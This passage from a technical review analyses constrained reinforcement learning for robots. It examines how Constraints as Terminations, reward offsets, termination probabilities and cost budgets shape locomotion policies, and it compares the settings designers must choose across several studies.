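The method uses only one multiplier, $\eta$, however many constraints feed into $\delta$. To reach a target survival probability $\rho$, a designer can train an additional critic to predict survival and raise $\eta$ whenever survival is too low. In the example above, the robot that constantly violates the constraints has a survival probability of about 3%. If the target were higher, $\eta$ would rise, and once it passed 0.05 the total reward would be positive and complying would earn more reward than violating. The update would find an offset that designers otherwise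 set by hand. However, Milosevic and colleagues kept $\eta$ fixed in their main experiments and left a full test of the update for later.

### Does assuming a positive reward lose generality?

An offset matters even when all rewards are already positive. Suppose a compliant policy earns 0.2 per step, while another earns 1.5 but has $\delta = 0.05$ at every step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, their returns are:

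| Offset per step | Compliant policy | Violating policy | Original reward per step at which violating breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 120 | 40 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 320 | 72 | 17 |

Without an offset, violating the limits is better than obeying them. Any offset above about 0.05 reverses this ranking, and larger offsets make the limits much stricter, even though the task and the termination probabilities stay the same.

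Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards "without loss of generality" before they add terminations to the objective. The assumption is harmless at that point, but not under CaT's own objective. If the worst possible reward is −3, perhaps during a rare crash, adding 3 to every reward guarantees a non-negative total, but it also makes every limit far stricter than adding 1 would.

Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step removes any incentive to violate a limit for its own sake, but it can also make the robot more timid. In the earlier stairs example, standing still was worth 87, and a climb with two early violations was worth about 84. Adding 1 to every step raises these values to 187 and 141, so standing still gains a larger advantage over climbing.

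A policy can meet the survival constraint and still be certain to fail later. Suppose a robot complies for 460 steps and then always violates a hard constraint. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its survival probability is $1-0.99^{460}$, or about 99%, because discounting acts as a clock with a 1% chance of stopping at each step, and it has usually stopped before the violation. At 50 steps per second, this robot fails after about nine seconds every time.

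### Where survival and cost budgets disagree

In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues used a different termination probability from CaT's:

$$\delta = 1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_i c_i\Big).$$

Here $c_i$ is the size of each violation, and $\lambda$ is a strictness setting, not a Lagrange multiplier. CaT uses only the largest $\delta$, while this formula adds up the violations, so reducing any of them lowers $\delta$. This formula also has no running estimate of the worst violation, so once $\lambda$ is fixed, the same violation gives the same $\delta$ throughout training. The theorem covers both formulas at any moment of training, but the experiments tested only this one.

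With this formula, the chance of surviving an accumulated cost $G$ is $e^{-\lambda G}$. Even so, a survival constraint can't, in general, replace a budget on accumulated cost.

One obstacle is that $\delta$ depends only on the current state and action, not on the cost already incurred. Suppose a robot can reach the same state by a route with cost 0 or a route with cost 1, and its next action also has cost 1. With a budget of 1, the action is allowed after the first route and forbidden after the second, but $\delta$ has to be the same in both cases. The policy would need the remaining budget as an input, as in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

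The survival probability also barely depends on the size of rare, very large costs. With $\lambda = 1$, two policies can each have a 90% chance of survival but very different average costs. One has a 16% chance of a violation of size 1 at the first step, for an average cost of 0.16. The other has a 10% chance of a violation of size 1,000, for an average cost of 100. A violation of size 10 already removes nearly all future reward, so increasing it to 1,000 changes almost nothing.

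The two constraints agree when the accumulated cost at the stopping time follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is $\tau$, the discounted cost is also $\tau$, and the survival probability is $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$. A budget of $d$ is therefore the same as requiring a survival probability of at least $1/(1+\lambda d)$. For $\lambda = 0.2$ and a budget of 5, the robot has to survive at least half the time.

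### Simulated humans and the value of doing nothing

Minimizing muscle effort is a plausible goal for a walking human, but the easiest way to do it is not to move. Milosevic and colleagues trained three simulated human bodies, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, on the reward

$$r = 1-\text{effort},$$

where effort is the average cubed muscle activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The 1 in this formula is a reward offset, and they added no other. All the remaining requirements became limits. The body had to move at 1.085 to 1.315 m/s, keep ground forces below 1.3 times its weight, use no more than a third of its muscles at once and avoid pressing hard against the ends of its joints' range.

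A motionless body earns a reward of nearly 1 but misses the minimum speed by 100%. At the final $\lambda$ of 0.2, this gives $\delta = 0.18$ at every step and a return of about 4. The trained 22-muscle body averaged a reward of 0.82 and a survival probability of 0.69, which corresponds to a return of roughly 57. If the reward were minus the effort, with no offset, the same walk would have a return of about −12 and staying motionless would have a return of nearly 0, so walking has the higher return only with the offset.

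All three bodies walked stably within about 5 to 10 million of the 100 million training steps, with episodes approaching the maximum of 1,000 steps. These episode lengths are direct evidence, lacking in most of the robot studies, that the bodies didn't learn to fall early. But the experiment had no comparison run with a negative effort reward, so it doesn't show that the offset kept the bodies walking.

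The baseline was Effort Weight Adaptation, an earlier method that keeps penalties in the reward and adjusts the weight on effort during training. The gait-match score, out of 100, compares joint angles and ground forces with data from healthy people. Each entry gives the best score, averaged over three training runs, and when it occurred.

| Body | Terminations | Adaptive effort penalty |
|---|---|---|
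| 18 muscles | 75.9, after 4 million steps | 75.8, after 20 million |
| 22 muscles | 70.1, after 31 million steps | 69.3, after 41 million |
| 90 muscles | 62.9, after 21 million steps | 64.6, after 90 million |

The scores are equal within the variation between runs. Milosevic and colleagues caution that the score is coarse and that the timing of the best result doesn't measure how fast a method learns. Neither method rewards gait match directly, but the team searched extensively for the limits that gave the highest human match, so the realism comes partly from that search. Training was smoother with terminations, which they attribute to having no reward weights that change during training.

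They also tested whether more pressure to survive would help. They removed effort from the 22-muscle body's objective and trained it for survival alone, which is the limiting case of a very large offset.

| | 1 − effort | Survival only |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| Average violation per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| Task reward per step | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Episode length (steps) | 922 | 935 |

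Survival didn't improve, so a larger offset probably couldn't help here. This result comes from one body and one training setup. The critic trained to predict survival estimated it at about 0.60 in both runs, well below the measured values. An automatic update that relied on this critic could keep raising $\eta$ after the body had met its target.

### Tasks with a cost budget and signed rewards

Safety Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks that allow an average cost of 25 per episode. Its rewards can be negative, so Milosevic and colleagues added a fixed offset of 0.1 to the reward at each step. They tested VT-MPO, which limits how far each update moves the policy, and AS-SAC, which encourages varied actions, on eight tasks with five runs each. After a million steps, VT-MPO met the cost limit on six tasks and AS-SAC on five. CPO also met it on six, but usually with less reward than the better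 of the two new algorithms.

On the four tasks with a speed limit, both algorithms kept the average cost at or below 3.5, when up to 25 was permitted. A method designed to work with a permitted cost could let the robot go faster by allowing more violations, up to that amount. Terminations don't set an acceptable amount of violation, so the robot has no reason to stop reducing violations once the average cost falls to 25.

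In one set of runs, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, switched abruptly from violating a speed limit to complying with it as $\lambda$ increased between runs. Each run kept $\lambda$ fixed throughout training. At $\lambda = 0.005$, AS-SAC earned a reward of 8,797 per episode with a cost of 975, so it was speeding almost all the time. At $\lambda = 0.05$, it earned 2,918 with a cost of 2.2. Raising $\lambda$ another tenfold barely changed the reward.

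The return formula explains this jump. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, speeding earns about 8.8 per step and complying about 2.9. At $\lambda = 0.005$, each speeding step has a $\delta$ of roughly 0.004, and the return is about 630 for speeding and 290 for complying. At $\lambda = 0.05$, $\delta$ is roughly 0.04, and the return for speeding falls to about 170, less than for complying. The formula also implies that an offset of about 12 per step would have made complying the better choice even at the lower $\lambda$, but the experiments didn't vary the offset in this way.

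The method failed on CarButton, where a simulated car has to reach buttons while avoiding hazards. VT-MPO and AS-SAC both had costs above 300, no lower than MPO without constraints. A negative total reward probably doesn't explain VT-MPO's failure, because its average reward plus the offset was positive. This explanation is harder to rule out for AS-SAC, because its objective contains another term that can be negative.

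That term measures how far the policy is from choosing actions uniformly at random. Standard implementations drop a constant from it, which is harmless in ordinary learning but changes the offset under terminations. For twelve joint commands between −1 and 1 and a weight of 0.01 on the term, the constant is $0.01\times 12\ln 2$, or about 0.08 per step. Milosevic and colleagues give an example in which dropping the constant changes the best policy. In practice, dropping it lowered AS-SAC's average reward on a four-legged running task from 2,779 to 1,895, with much more variation between runs, but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah. A designer who moves CaT to a different learning algorithm could therefore change the strictness of every limit without noticing.

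They also checked whether a fit to the exponential distribution described above predicts when terminations can replace a budget. Policies trained without constraints roughly fitted it on three tasks, all with speed limits. VT-MPO met the budget on all three, but also on three of the five tasks that didn't fit. On most of those five, the unconstrained policy rarely violated anything, so there was little data to judge by. A good fit is therefore encouraging, but a poor fit is only weak evidence that the method will fail.

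### Rewriting the leftover penalties for a lunar robot

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) changes each penalty separately instead of using an offset to fix the sign of the whole reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used CaT and PPO to train a simulated Go2 with a six-joint arm, under lunar gravity, to bring its gripper to a target position and orientation up to 2.5 m away.

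Their argument starts from a reward with a task term $r^+$ and a penalty $w\psi$ on some quantity $\psi$, such as motor power. After a violation, the robot receives

$$(1-\delta)\,r^+ - w\,(1-\delta)\,\psi.$$

The violation therefore reduces the penalty as well as the task reward. Power is torque times speed, so a robot that exceeds its torque limit also tends to use a lot of power, and the violation reduces the penalty for that power. At $\delta = 1$, the penalty disappears. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that penalties under CaT create an incentive to violate constraints. They therefore express every such term as a bounded positive reward, $w\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, where $\mu$ sets the scale. The term is largest when the robot uses no power and shrinks towards zero as power rises.

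However, the factor $1-\delta$ also weakens the positive form. Suppose the task reward is 1 and the power penalty is 0.1 for a gentle step and 0.5 for a violent one. In a simplified positive form, one minus the penalty, these steps earn 0.9 and 0.5.

| | Penalty | Positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a gentle step, no violation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Same advantage at δ = 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Same advantage at δ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
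| Power term for a violent step, no violation | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same term at δ = 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.375 |
| Total reward lost on a violent step at δ = 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Both forms lose a quarter of their ability to distinguish gentle from violent steps, and all of it at $\delta = 1$. The rule doesn't preserve the incentive to save power during a violation, but it does ensure that a violation lowers the reward. In the positive form a violation shrinks a gain, whereas in the penalty form it shrinks a loss and so raises the reward.

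A violation benefits the robot only when the penalties outweigh everything else it expects to receive, so the sign of the power term doesn't determine this by itself. In this example, the violent step has a total reward of 0.5 even with the penalty, so the robot still loses 0.125 by violating the constraint. Applying $1-\delta$ to the task reward and leaving the current penalty at full strength wouldn't be enough to remove the incentive to violate, because a termination would still cut off the penalties at later steps.

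For small $\psi$, the exponential is close to $1-\psi/\mu$, so the rule amounts to a penalty plus a constant. By Milosevic and colleagues' theorem, that constant also raises the effective penalty for every violation, which is why the last row of the table differs by a factor of three. The exponential never drops below zero, whereas no constant can keep the total positive if the penalty can grow without bound.

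The floor weakens learning when a policy uses a lot of power, because a small reduction barely raises the exponential. The lunar robot's leg-power term uses $\mu = 450$ W, so cutting power from 100 W to zero raises the exponential by 0.20, but cutting it from 1,000 W to 900 W raises it by only 0.03.

Positive terms also reward a robot for standing still. In the lunar reward, a motionless robot receives nearly the full 1.15 available for low power and smooth commands, plus part of the 0.4 for stability. Reaching the target adds up to 5, but at the speed limit of 0.25 m/s the farthest target takes almost nine seconds to approach. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 steps per second, discounting reduces that reward to about 1% of its value at the start, or roughly 0.06. Partial progress adds a little, but walking is only worthwhile if it uses nearly as little power as standing and is nearly as smooth.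 The trained robot did reach its targets, probably helped by training that began with nearby targets and gradually moved them farther away.

### What the lunar experiments tested

On easy terrain, the gripper's average error was 3.2 cm in position and 6.8° in orientation. On the steepest craters, which sloped at about 30°, the position error rose to around 13 cm. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues then trained a second policy with only the hard constraints, which covered falls, excessive foot forces and contact by any part other than the feet. They compared the two policies by the share of time that 5,000 simulated robots spent over each soft limit on easy rough ground.

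| Soft limit | All constraints | Hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque, 35 Nm | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Hip and thigh torque, 23.5 Nm | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Joint speed, 30 rad/s | 0% | 4.89% |
| Body speed, 0.25 m/s | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Joint distance from default pose, 0.4 rad | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Stumbling | 0% | 3.42% |
| Foot slip, 0.2 m/s | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The policy with all constraints never violated a hard constraint in these tests. The simulator kept running after violations, so early termination doesn't explain this result. The soft limits nearly eliminated excess knee torque, halved the time above the body-speed limit and made no difference to hip and thigh torque, which was already within its limit.

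The body-speed limit conflicts with the task. A robot moving at 0.25 m/s for the whole ten-second episode covers exactly 2.5 m, so it can't reach the farthest targets with time to spare. Exceeding the limit is therefore a trade-off between positive rewards, which CaT permits for soft constraints. It doesn't indicate an incentive to violate the limit for its own sake. On hills, time above this limit rose from 11.7% at the easiest level to 15.1% at the hardest.

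Two further policies were each trained without one soft constraint. Without the body-speed limit, the share of time above 0.25 m/s rose to 21.8%. Without the joint-position limit, the share of time outside that limit rose to 52.9%. Both times the other violations changed little, so the designer could remove either of these two limits without retuning the rest.

None of this tests the rule about penalties, because all four policies used positive terms. The preliminary version, *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, had larger errors of 4 cm and 8.1°. But the later version also changed the stability reward, the constraints and the terrain, so the improvement can't be credited to the rule. A direct test would train the same robot with penalties, with penalties plus a constant, and with exponential rewards. Comparing the first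 two would show the effect of the reward's sign, and the last two the effect of its exponential shape.

The closest existing evidence, from Kordos and colleagues' Go2, doesn't support a general ban on penalties. The lunar study warns about terms like power penalties, but adding one to the CaT limits lowered the Go2's worst violation rate. The penalty was small and phased in gradually, so the total reward could have stayed positive for most of training. If it did, a violation would still have lost the robot more reward than it avoided in penalties.

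## The numbers a designer still has to choose

A penalty on motor power needs one number, its weight. The positive form that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues recommend, $w\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, also needs a scale, $\mu$. Similarly, a torque constraint replaces the penalty's weight with a limit and at least one setting that determines how strictly the limit applies. Moving penalties out of the reward doesn't necessarily leave fewer numbers, so the case for doing it depends on whether the new ones are easier to choose.

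### Counting the settings

Four published setups allow a rough comparison: Rudin and colleagues' weighted sum for ANYmal, Kim and colleagues' cost budgets for Raibo, Chane-Sane and colleagues' use of CaT on Solo-12 with speed tracking as a reward, and the arm-equipped Go2 in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*.

The count includes every number in the reward, the constraints and their enforcement. A value that several joints or feet share counts once, so CaT's 60-odd constraint components reduce to nine limits, or ten if speed tracking is also a constraint. A permitted range also counts once. The count excludes yes-or-no choices, such as whether a constraint is hard or soft, and the settings of the learning algorithm, the simulator and the training terrain. CaT is assumed to use the usual two tracking terms. A kernel width is the scale of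 an exponential reward, such as the 0.25 in Rudin and colleagues' tracking terms.

| Numbers to choose | Weighted sum (2021) | Cost budgets (2023) | CaT (2024) | Lunar robot (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Kernel widths | 2 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Other numbers in the reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Limits and gait timing | 0 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Budgets | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum termination probabilities | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
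| Schedule for these probabilities | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Averaging rate or barrier settings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Thresholds that switch constraints on or off | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 23 | 19 | 47 |

The weighted sum has the fewest settings. Rudin and colleagues' reward is a typical length, since Kim and colleagues list earlier walking controllers with 6 to 14 reward terms. The lunar robot's total of 47 is high partly because 23 of those numbers are for a different task, reaching a pose with the gripper. The other 24 are close to the totals for the two earlier constrained setups.

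Most of those 23 numbers are kernel widths and the errors at which they change. The position reward is $\exp(-e/\sigma)$, where $e$ is the gripper's distance from its target and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which shrinks in steps as the gripper approaches so that small improvements still raise the reward. With the published widths, $\sigma$ drops from 0.15 to 0.05 m when the error falls below 10 cm, which cuts the reward from 0.51 to 0.14. A gripper 3.2 cm from its target gets a position reward of 0.28, less than it would get just outside 10 cm. It has to get within 1.7 cm to exceed that earlier reward.

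The trained robot nevertheless reached an average position error of 3.2 cm, so this jump didn't stop it from getting closer. The orientation reward has a similar jump at 5.7°. The average orientation error was 6.8°, just outside that threshold, though this may be a coincidence. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues acknowledge the jumps and suggest a width that varies smoothly. Positive rewards avoid the sign problem of penalties, but they can still favour the wrong behaviour if their scales are badly chosen.

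### Hardware limits, preferences and enforcement settings

The totals weight all settings equally, although some are much easier to choose than others. A motor's data sheet gives its maximum torque and speed, and Kim and colleagues read both automatically from robot description files, which specify a robot's construction for a simulator. Other limits have physical units but are preferences that no data sheet contains. For example, Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted each foot to stay in the air for at least 0.25 s, no more than two feet on the ground and hip angles within 0.2 rad.

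Enforcement settings have no physical meaning, so a designer can't find them by measuring the robot. They include CaT's maximum termination probability $p^{\max}$, its schedule, CaT's averaging rate for the worst recent violation, and the steepness of Kim and colleagues' logarithmic barrier.

Even hardware limits require some judgement. Two research groups used CaT to train the Unitree Go2 and chose different values:

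| Soft limit | Kordos and colleagues | Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hip and thigh torque | 20 Nm | 23.5 Nm |
| Knee torque | 20 Nm | 35 Nm |
| Joint speed | 25 rad/s | 30 rad/s |

The permitted knee torque differs by 75% on the same robot. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues explain that the motors can exceed their limits for short periods, but they wanted to reduce wear and overheating on long missions. A data sheet gives the motor's rating, but the designer still has to decide how much margin to leave.

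Researchers can also reuse limits from earlier projects without justifying them again. Kordos and colleagues' other three soft limits on the Go2 are 800 rad/s² for joint acceleration, 80 for action rate and 0.1 rad for body tilt, the same values Chane-Sane and colleagues had used on the smaller Solo-12. These values may suit both robots, but a limit with a physical unit wasn't necessarily derived from the robot it applies to.

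### Joint torque

In the weighted sum, the only number the designer chooses for torque is the weight on its square, 0.00002. At 20 Nm, each additional newton-metre at one joint lowers the reward by about $2\times 0.00002\times 20 = 0.0008$ per step, whatever the motor's rating.

Kim and colleagues replaced this one setting with a limit, a budget and the weight of the torque penalty they kept in the reward. Their results suggest that the limit rarely restricted the robots much. The torque cost was at most 0.004 on all seven robots, far below the budget.

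Their P3O run gives stronger evidence, because the costs for joint position and foot slip settled at their budgets while the torque cost stayed at 0.000. Something other than the constraint was therefore keeping torque low. The remaining penalty is a likely reason, and its weight was the only reward coefficient they had to adjust for each robot.

For torque, CaT on Solo-12 uses a limit of 3 Nm instead of a penalty weight, with enforcement settings shared with other constraints. A designer who fits stronger motors can raise that one limit. But the constraint has no effect below the limit, so a robot that uses 2.9 Nm throughout its walk gets the same return as one that uses 1 Nm, if both earn the same task reward and respect their other limits.

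Designers who also want efficiency have to add back a reward term for it. Kordos and colleagues found that varying the final weight of their power penalty traded efficiency against the robot's ability to cross rough terrain. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set the kernel width of their lunar robot's leg-power reward to half the legs' nominal peak power, so the hardware helps determine one of the reward's two numbers.

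A torque penalty uses a single weight both to protect the motor and to save energy. Moving torque into a constraint separates these aims. The designer can base the torque limit mostly on the hardware, but still has to decide how much speed or agility to give up for efficiency.

### Foot air time

A designer has no hardware limit to start from when choosing an air time. Rudin and colleagues' reward uses a reference time of 0.5 s and a weight of 2. Before scaling by the time step, a foot that lands after 0.3 s in the air lowers the reward by 0.4, while one that lands after 0.8 s raises it by 0.6. The term keeps rewarding longer steps, so only the other reward terms stop the robot from taking very long ones.

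With CaT, a foot has to stay up for at least 0.25 s, and staying up longer has no effect on termination under this constraint. A landing after 0.2 s falls short by 0.05 s. If the worst recent shortfall is 0.1 s and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25, the termination probability for that landing is 0.125. The designer no longer needs a weight for air time, but has to decide when the constraint applies. Chane-Sane and colleagues apply it only on flat ground and when the commanded speed is high enough, which adds two thresholds.

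Their paper gives no value for either threshold. According to Kordos and colleagues, the ground counts as rough when the standard deviation of its measured heights exceeds 1.5 cm. They had to program this switch from the description because the public CaT code doesn't include it. Over the robot's height grid, which is about a metre long, an even 3° slope has a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 cm, so any steeper slope turns off the style constraints, even if the surface is perfectly smooth.

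Kim and colleagues set step timing with a clock instead. Each foot should be in the air for half of every cycle, so at two cycles per second it would spend 0.25 s in the air each time. Their budget for the gait constraint is 0.25, which on a quadruped allows one of the four feet to be out of step all the time. The designer can describe this allowance in plain terms, but has no measurement to show that it should be one foot rather than half or double that.

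Changing an air-time limit may not fix an unsuitable gait. Kordos and colleagues tried limits of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 s on the Go2, while also allowing at most two feet on the ground at once. None produced the efficient trot that the robot learned without gait constraints. The contact limit may have been the reason, because a trotting robot may briefly need more than two feet on the ground when it switches from one diagonal pair to the other.

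The lunar robot's reward instead favors keeping at least three feet on the ground. Its stability term is zero with fewer, because the calculation needs three points of support. This suits a robot that moves slowly across craters, while a limit of two feet suits a brisk trot. Both rules use the same unit, so the designer has to choose between them based on what the robot should do.

### Where physical units help

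When a limit is in physical units, the designer knows which way to change it and roughly what to expect. Solo-12 learned to walk in a crouch when Chane-Sane and colleagues added one limit on body height. Mini-cheetah learned a similar gait when Kim and colleagues changed its permitted body height and hip angles. With a penalty, the designer would have to find out what weight produces a crouch of a given height.

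Constraints based on physical limits can also be easier to transfer to another robot, because the new robot's description file supplies its motor limits. Kim and colleagues argue that penalties transfer less well because the size of each term changes with the robot, so the same weights balance the terms differently.

Their own setup didn't transfer perfectly, though. In a version with an exponential tracking reward, the mean tracking error rose from 0.367 on Raibo to 0.547 on the heavier ANYmal C, with the weights adjusted only for mass. The errors varied widely within each test, and the result doesn't show how much further tuning would have helped ANYmal C.

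The remaining reward weights also depend on each other. Kim and colleagues raised the tracking weight from 10 to 200 and the torque weight from 0.005 to 0.03 when they replaced their squared tracking penalty with the exponential reward. Having constraints in physical units didn't help them choose these two weights.

Some limits in physical units also required a training run first. Kim and colleagues chose the limits on foot slip and unwanted body motion from training logs. This is still trial and error, although it is easier to tell whether a foot slides at 0.2 m/s than whether a slip penalty has the right weight.

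Constraints in physical units can still need retuning for a new task, although Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues claim that "nothing needs retuning when the task changes". Their own body-speed limit leaves the robot only just enough time to reach the farthest target. A designer who moved that target from 2.5 m to 3 m would have to raise the limit, lengthen the episode or let the robot violate the limit to arrive in time. New terrain can also require a new limit, as when a tilt limit meant for flat ground kept Solo-12 from climbing.

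### How much the barrier settings matter

The clearest published test of an enforcement setting is Kim and colleagues' experiment with barrier steepness, $\beta$. They trained Raibo with three values of $\beta$ and kept every limit and budget the same.

| Barrier steepness β | Unwanted body motion | Foot slip (m/s) | Foot clearance (m) | Joint-position cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.004 |
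| 100 (their choice) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.023 |
| Required | at most 0.35 | at most 0.20 | at least 0.07 | at most 0.025 |

At $\beta = 10$, the robot slid its feet about half as fast as at $\beta = 100$ and lifted them 3 cm higher. In this experiment, $\beta$ acted like a weight on all the constraints at once, because it determined how far inside the permitted range the robot stayed.

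Kim and colleagues point out that these changes are modest for a hundredfold range, and they used $\beta = 100$ for every robot. Using one value throughout is much better than searching for a dozen weights per robot. But the designer can't predict foot slip from the slip budget alone, since Raibo met the same budget with slips of 0.07, 0.15 and 0.20 m/s.

Reducing the other barrier setting, $\alpha$, to a tenth of its usual value left the final costs almost the same. The budgets have been tested less. Kim and colleagues varied the clearance requirement to show that the robot would follow it, but they didn't systematically vary the other budgets and measure the effect on task performance. In their results, unwanted body motion ended between 0.29 and 0.33 on all seven robots, close to the budget of 0.35, so tightening this budget would probably change how they walk. Loosening the torque budget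 slightly would probably change very little, because no robot came close to using all of it.

### The missing sweep of termination probabilities

There is less evidence about how to choose $p^{\max}$. Chane-Sane and colleagues report results for their usual schedule and for the failed version with only hard constraints, but for nothing in between. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use the same schedule endpoints and remove whole constraints, but don't vary $p^{\max}$.

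A small change in $p^{\max}$ could make a large difference. In the earlier example of a robot at the foot of a staircase, standing still was worth 87 and a perfect climb was worth 150. If the climb begins with two violations that each have the maximum termination probability, it is worth

$$150\,(1-p^{\max})^2.$$

At $p^{\max} = 0.20$, this is 96, so the robot should climb. At 0.25, it is 84, so the robot should stand still. The best choice changes at about 0.24. Real robots face many different situations, which may smooth out such a change, but an average violation rate could hide that a robot has stopped attempting one kind of obstacle.

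Milosevic and colleagues' simulated runner switched just as abruptly from exceeding its speed limit to obeying it. They used a different termination formula, so the result doesn't provide a value for $p^{\max}$. It does suggest that a sweep should include closely spaced values and report task success as well as violations.

Several later projects, including Leziart and colleagues' humanoid and Kordos and colleagues' Go2, also used a final value of 0.25 for most or all of their soft constraints. So 0.25 can work on different robots, but these results don't show how close any robot was to failure or whether a different value would have worked better. Dadiotis and colleagues chose values from 0.01 to 1 for different constraints, so the common default may not suit every quantity.

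Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues note that soft constraints with the same $p^{\max}$ don't have equal influence, because CaT scales each violation by the worst recent violation of the same constraint. Suppose $p^{\max}$ is 0.25, the worst excess torque is 10 Nm and the worst excess body speed is 0.1 m/s. An excess of 1 Nm then has a termination probability of 0.025, while an excess of 0.05 m/s has one of 0.125. If both happen on the same step, only the speed violation affects the termination probability. The designer didn't choose this fivefold difference, and it can change during training as the worst violations change.

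A fair comparison of two values of $p^{\max}$ has to keep the reward offset fixed, because the offset also affects how strict the limits are. It should also keep the averaging rate fixed, which is difficult across projects because Chane-Sane and colleagues don't publish the rate they used.

The designer also has to choose a schedule for $p^{\max}$. Chane-Sane and colleagues raise it throughout training, so the constraints reach full strictness only at the end. For the lunar robot, $p^{\max}$ reaches its final value after 60% of training and stays there for the remaining 40%. Ending the increase earlier gives the robot more time to adapt to strict limits but less time to explore before they apply. Neither study tests when the increase should end.
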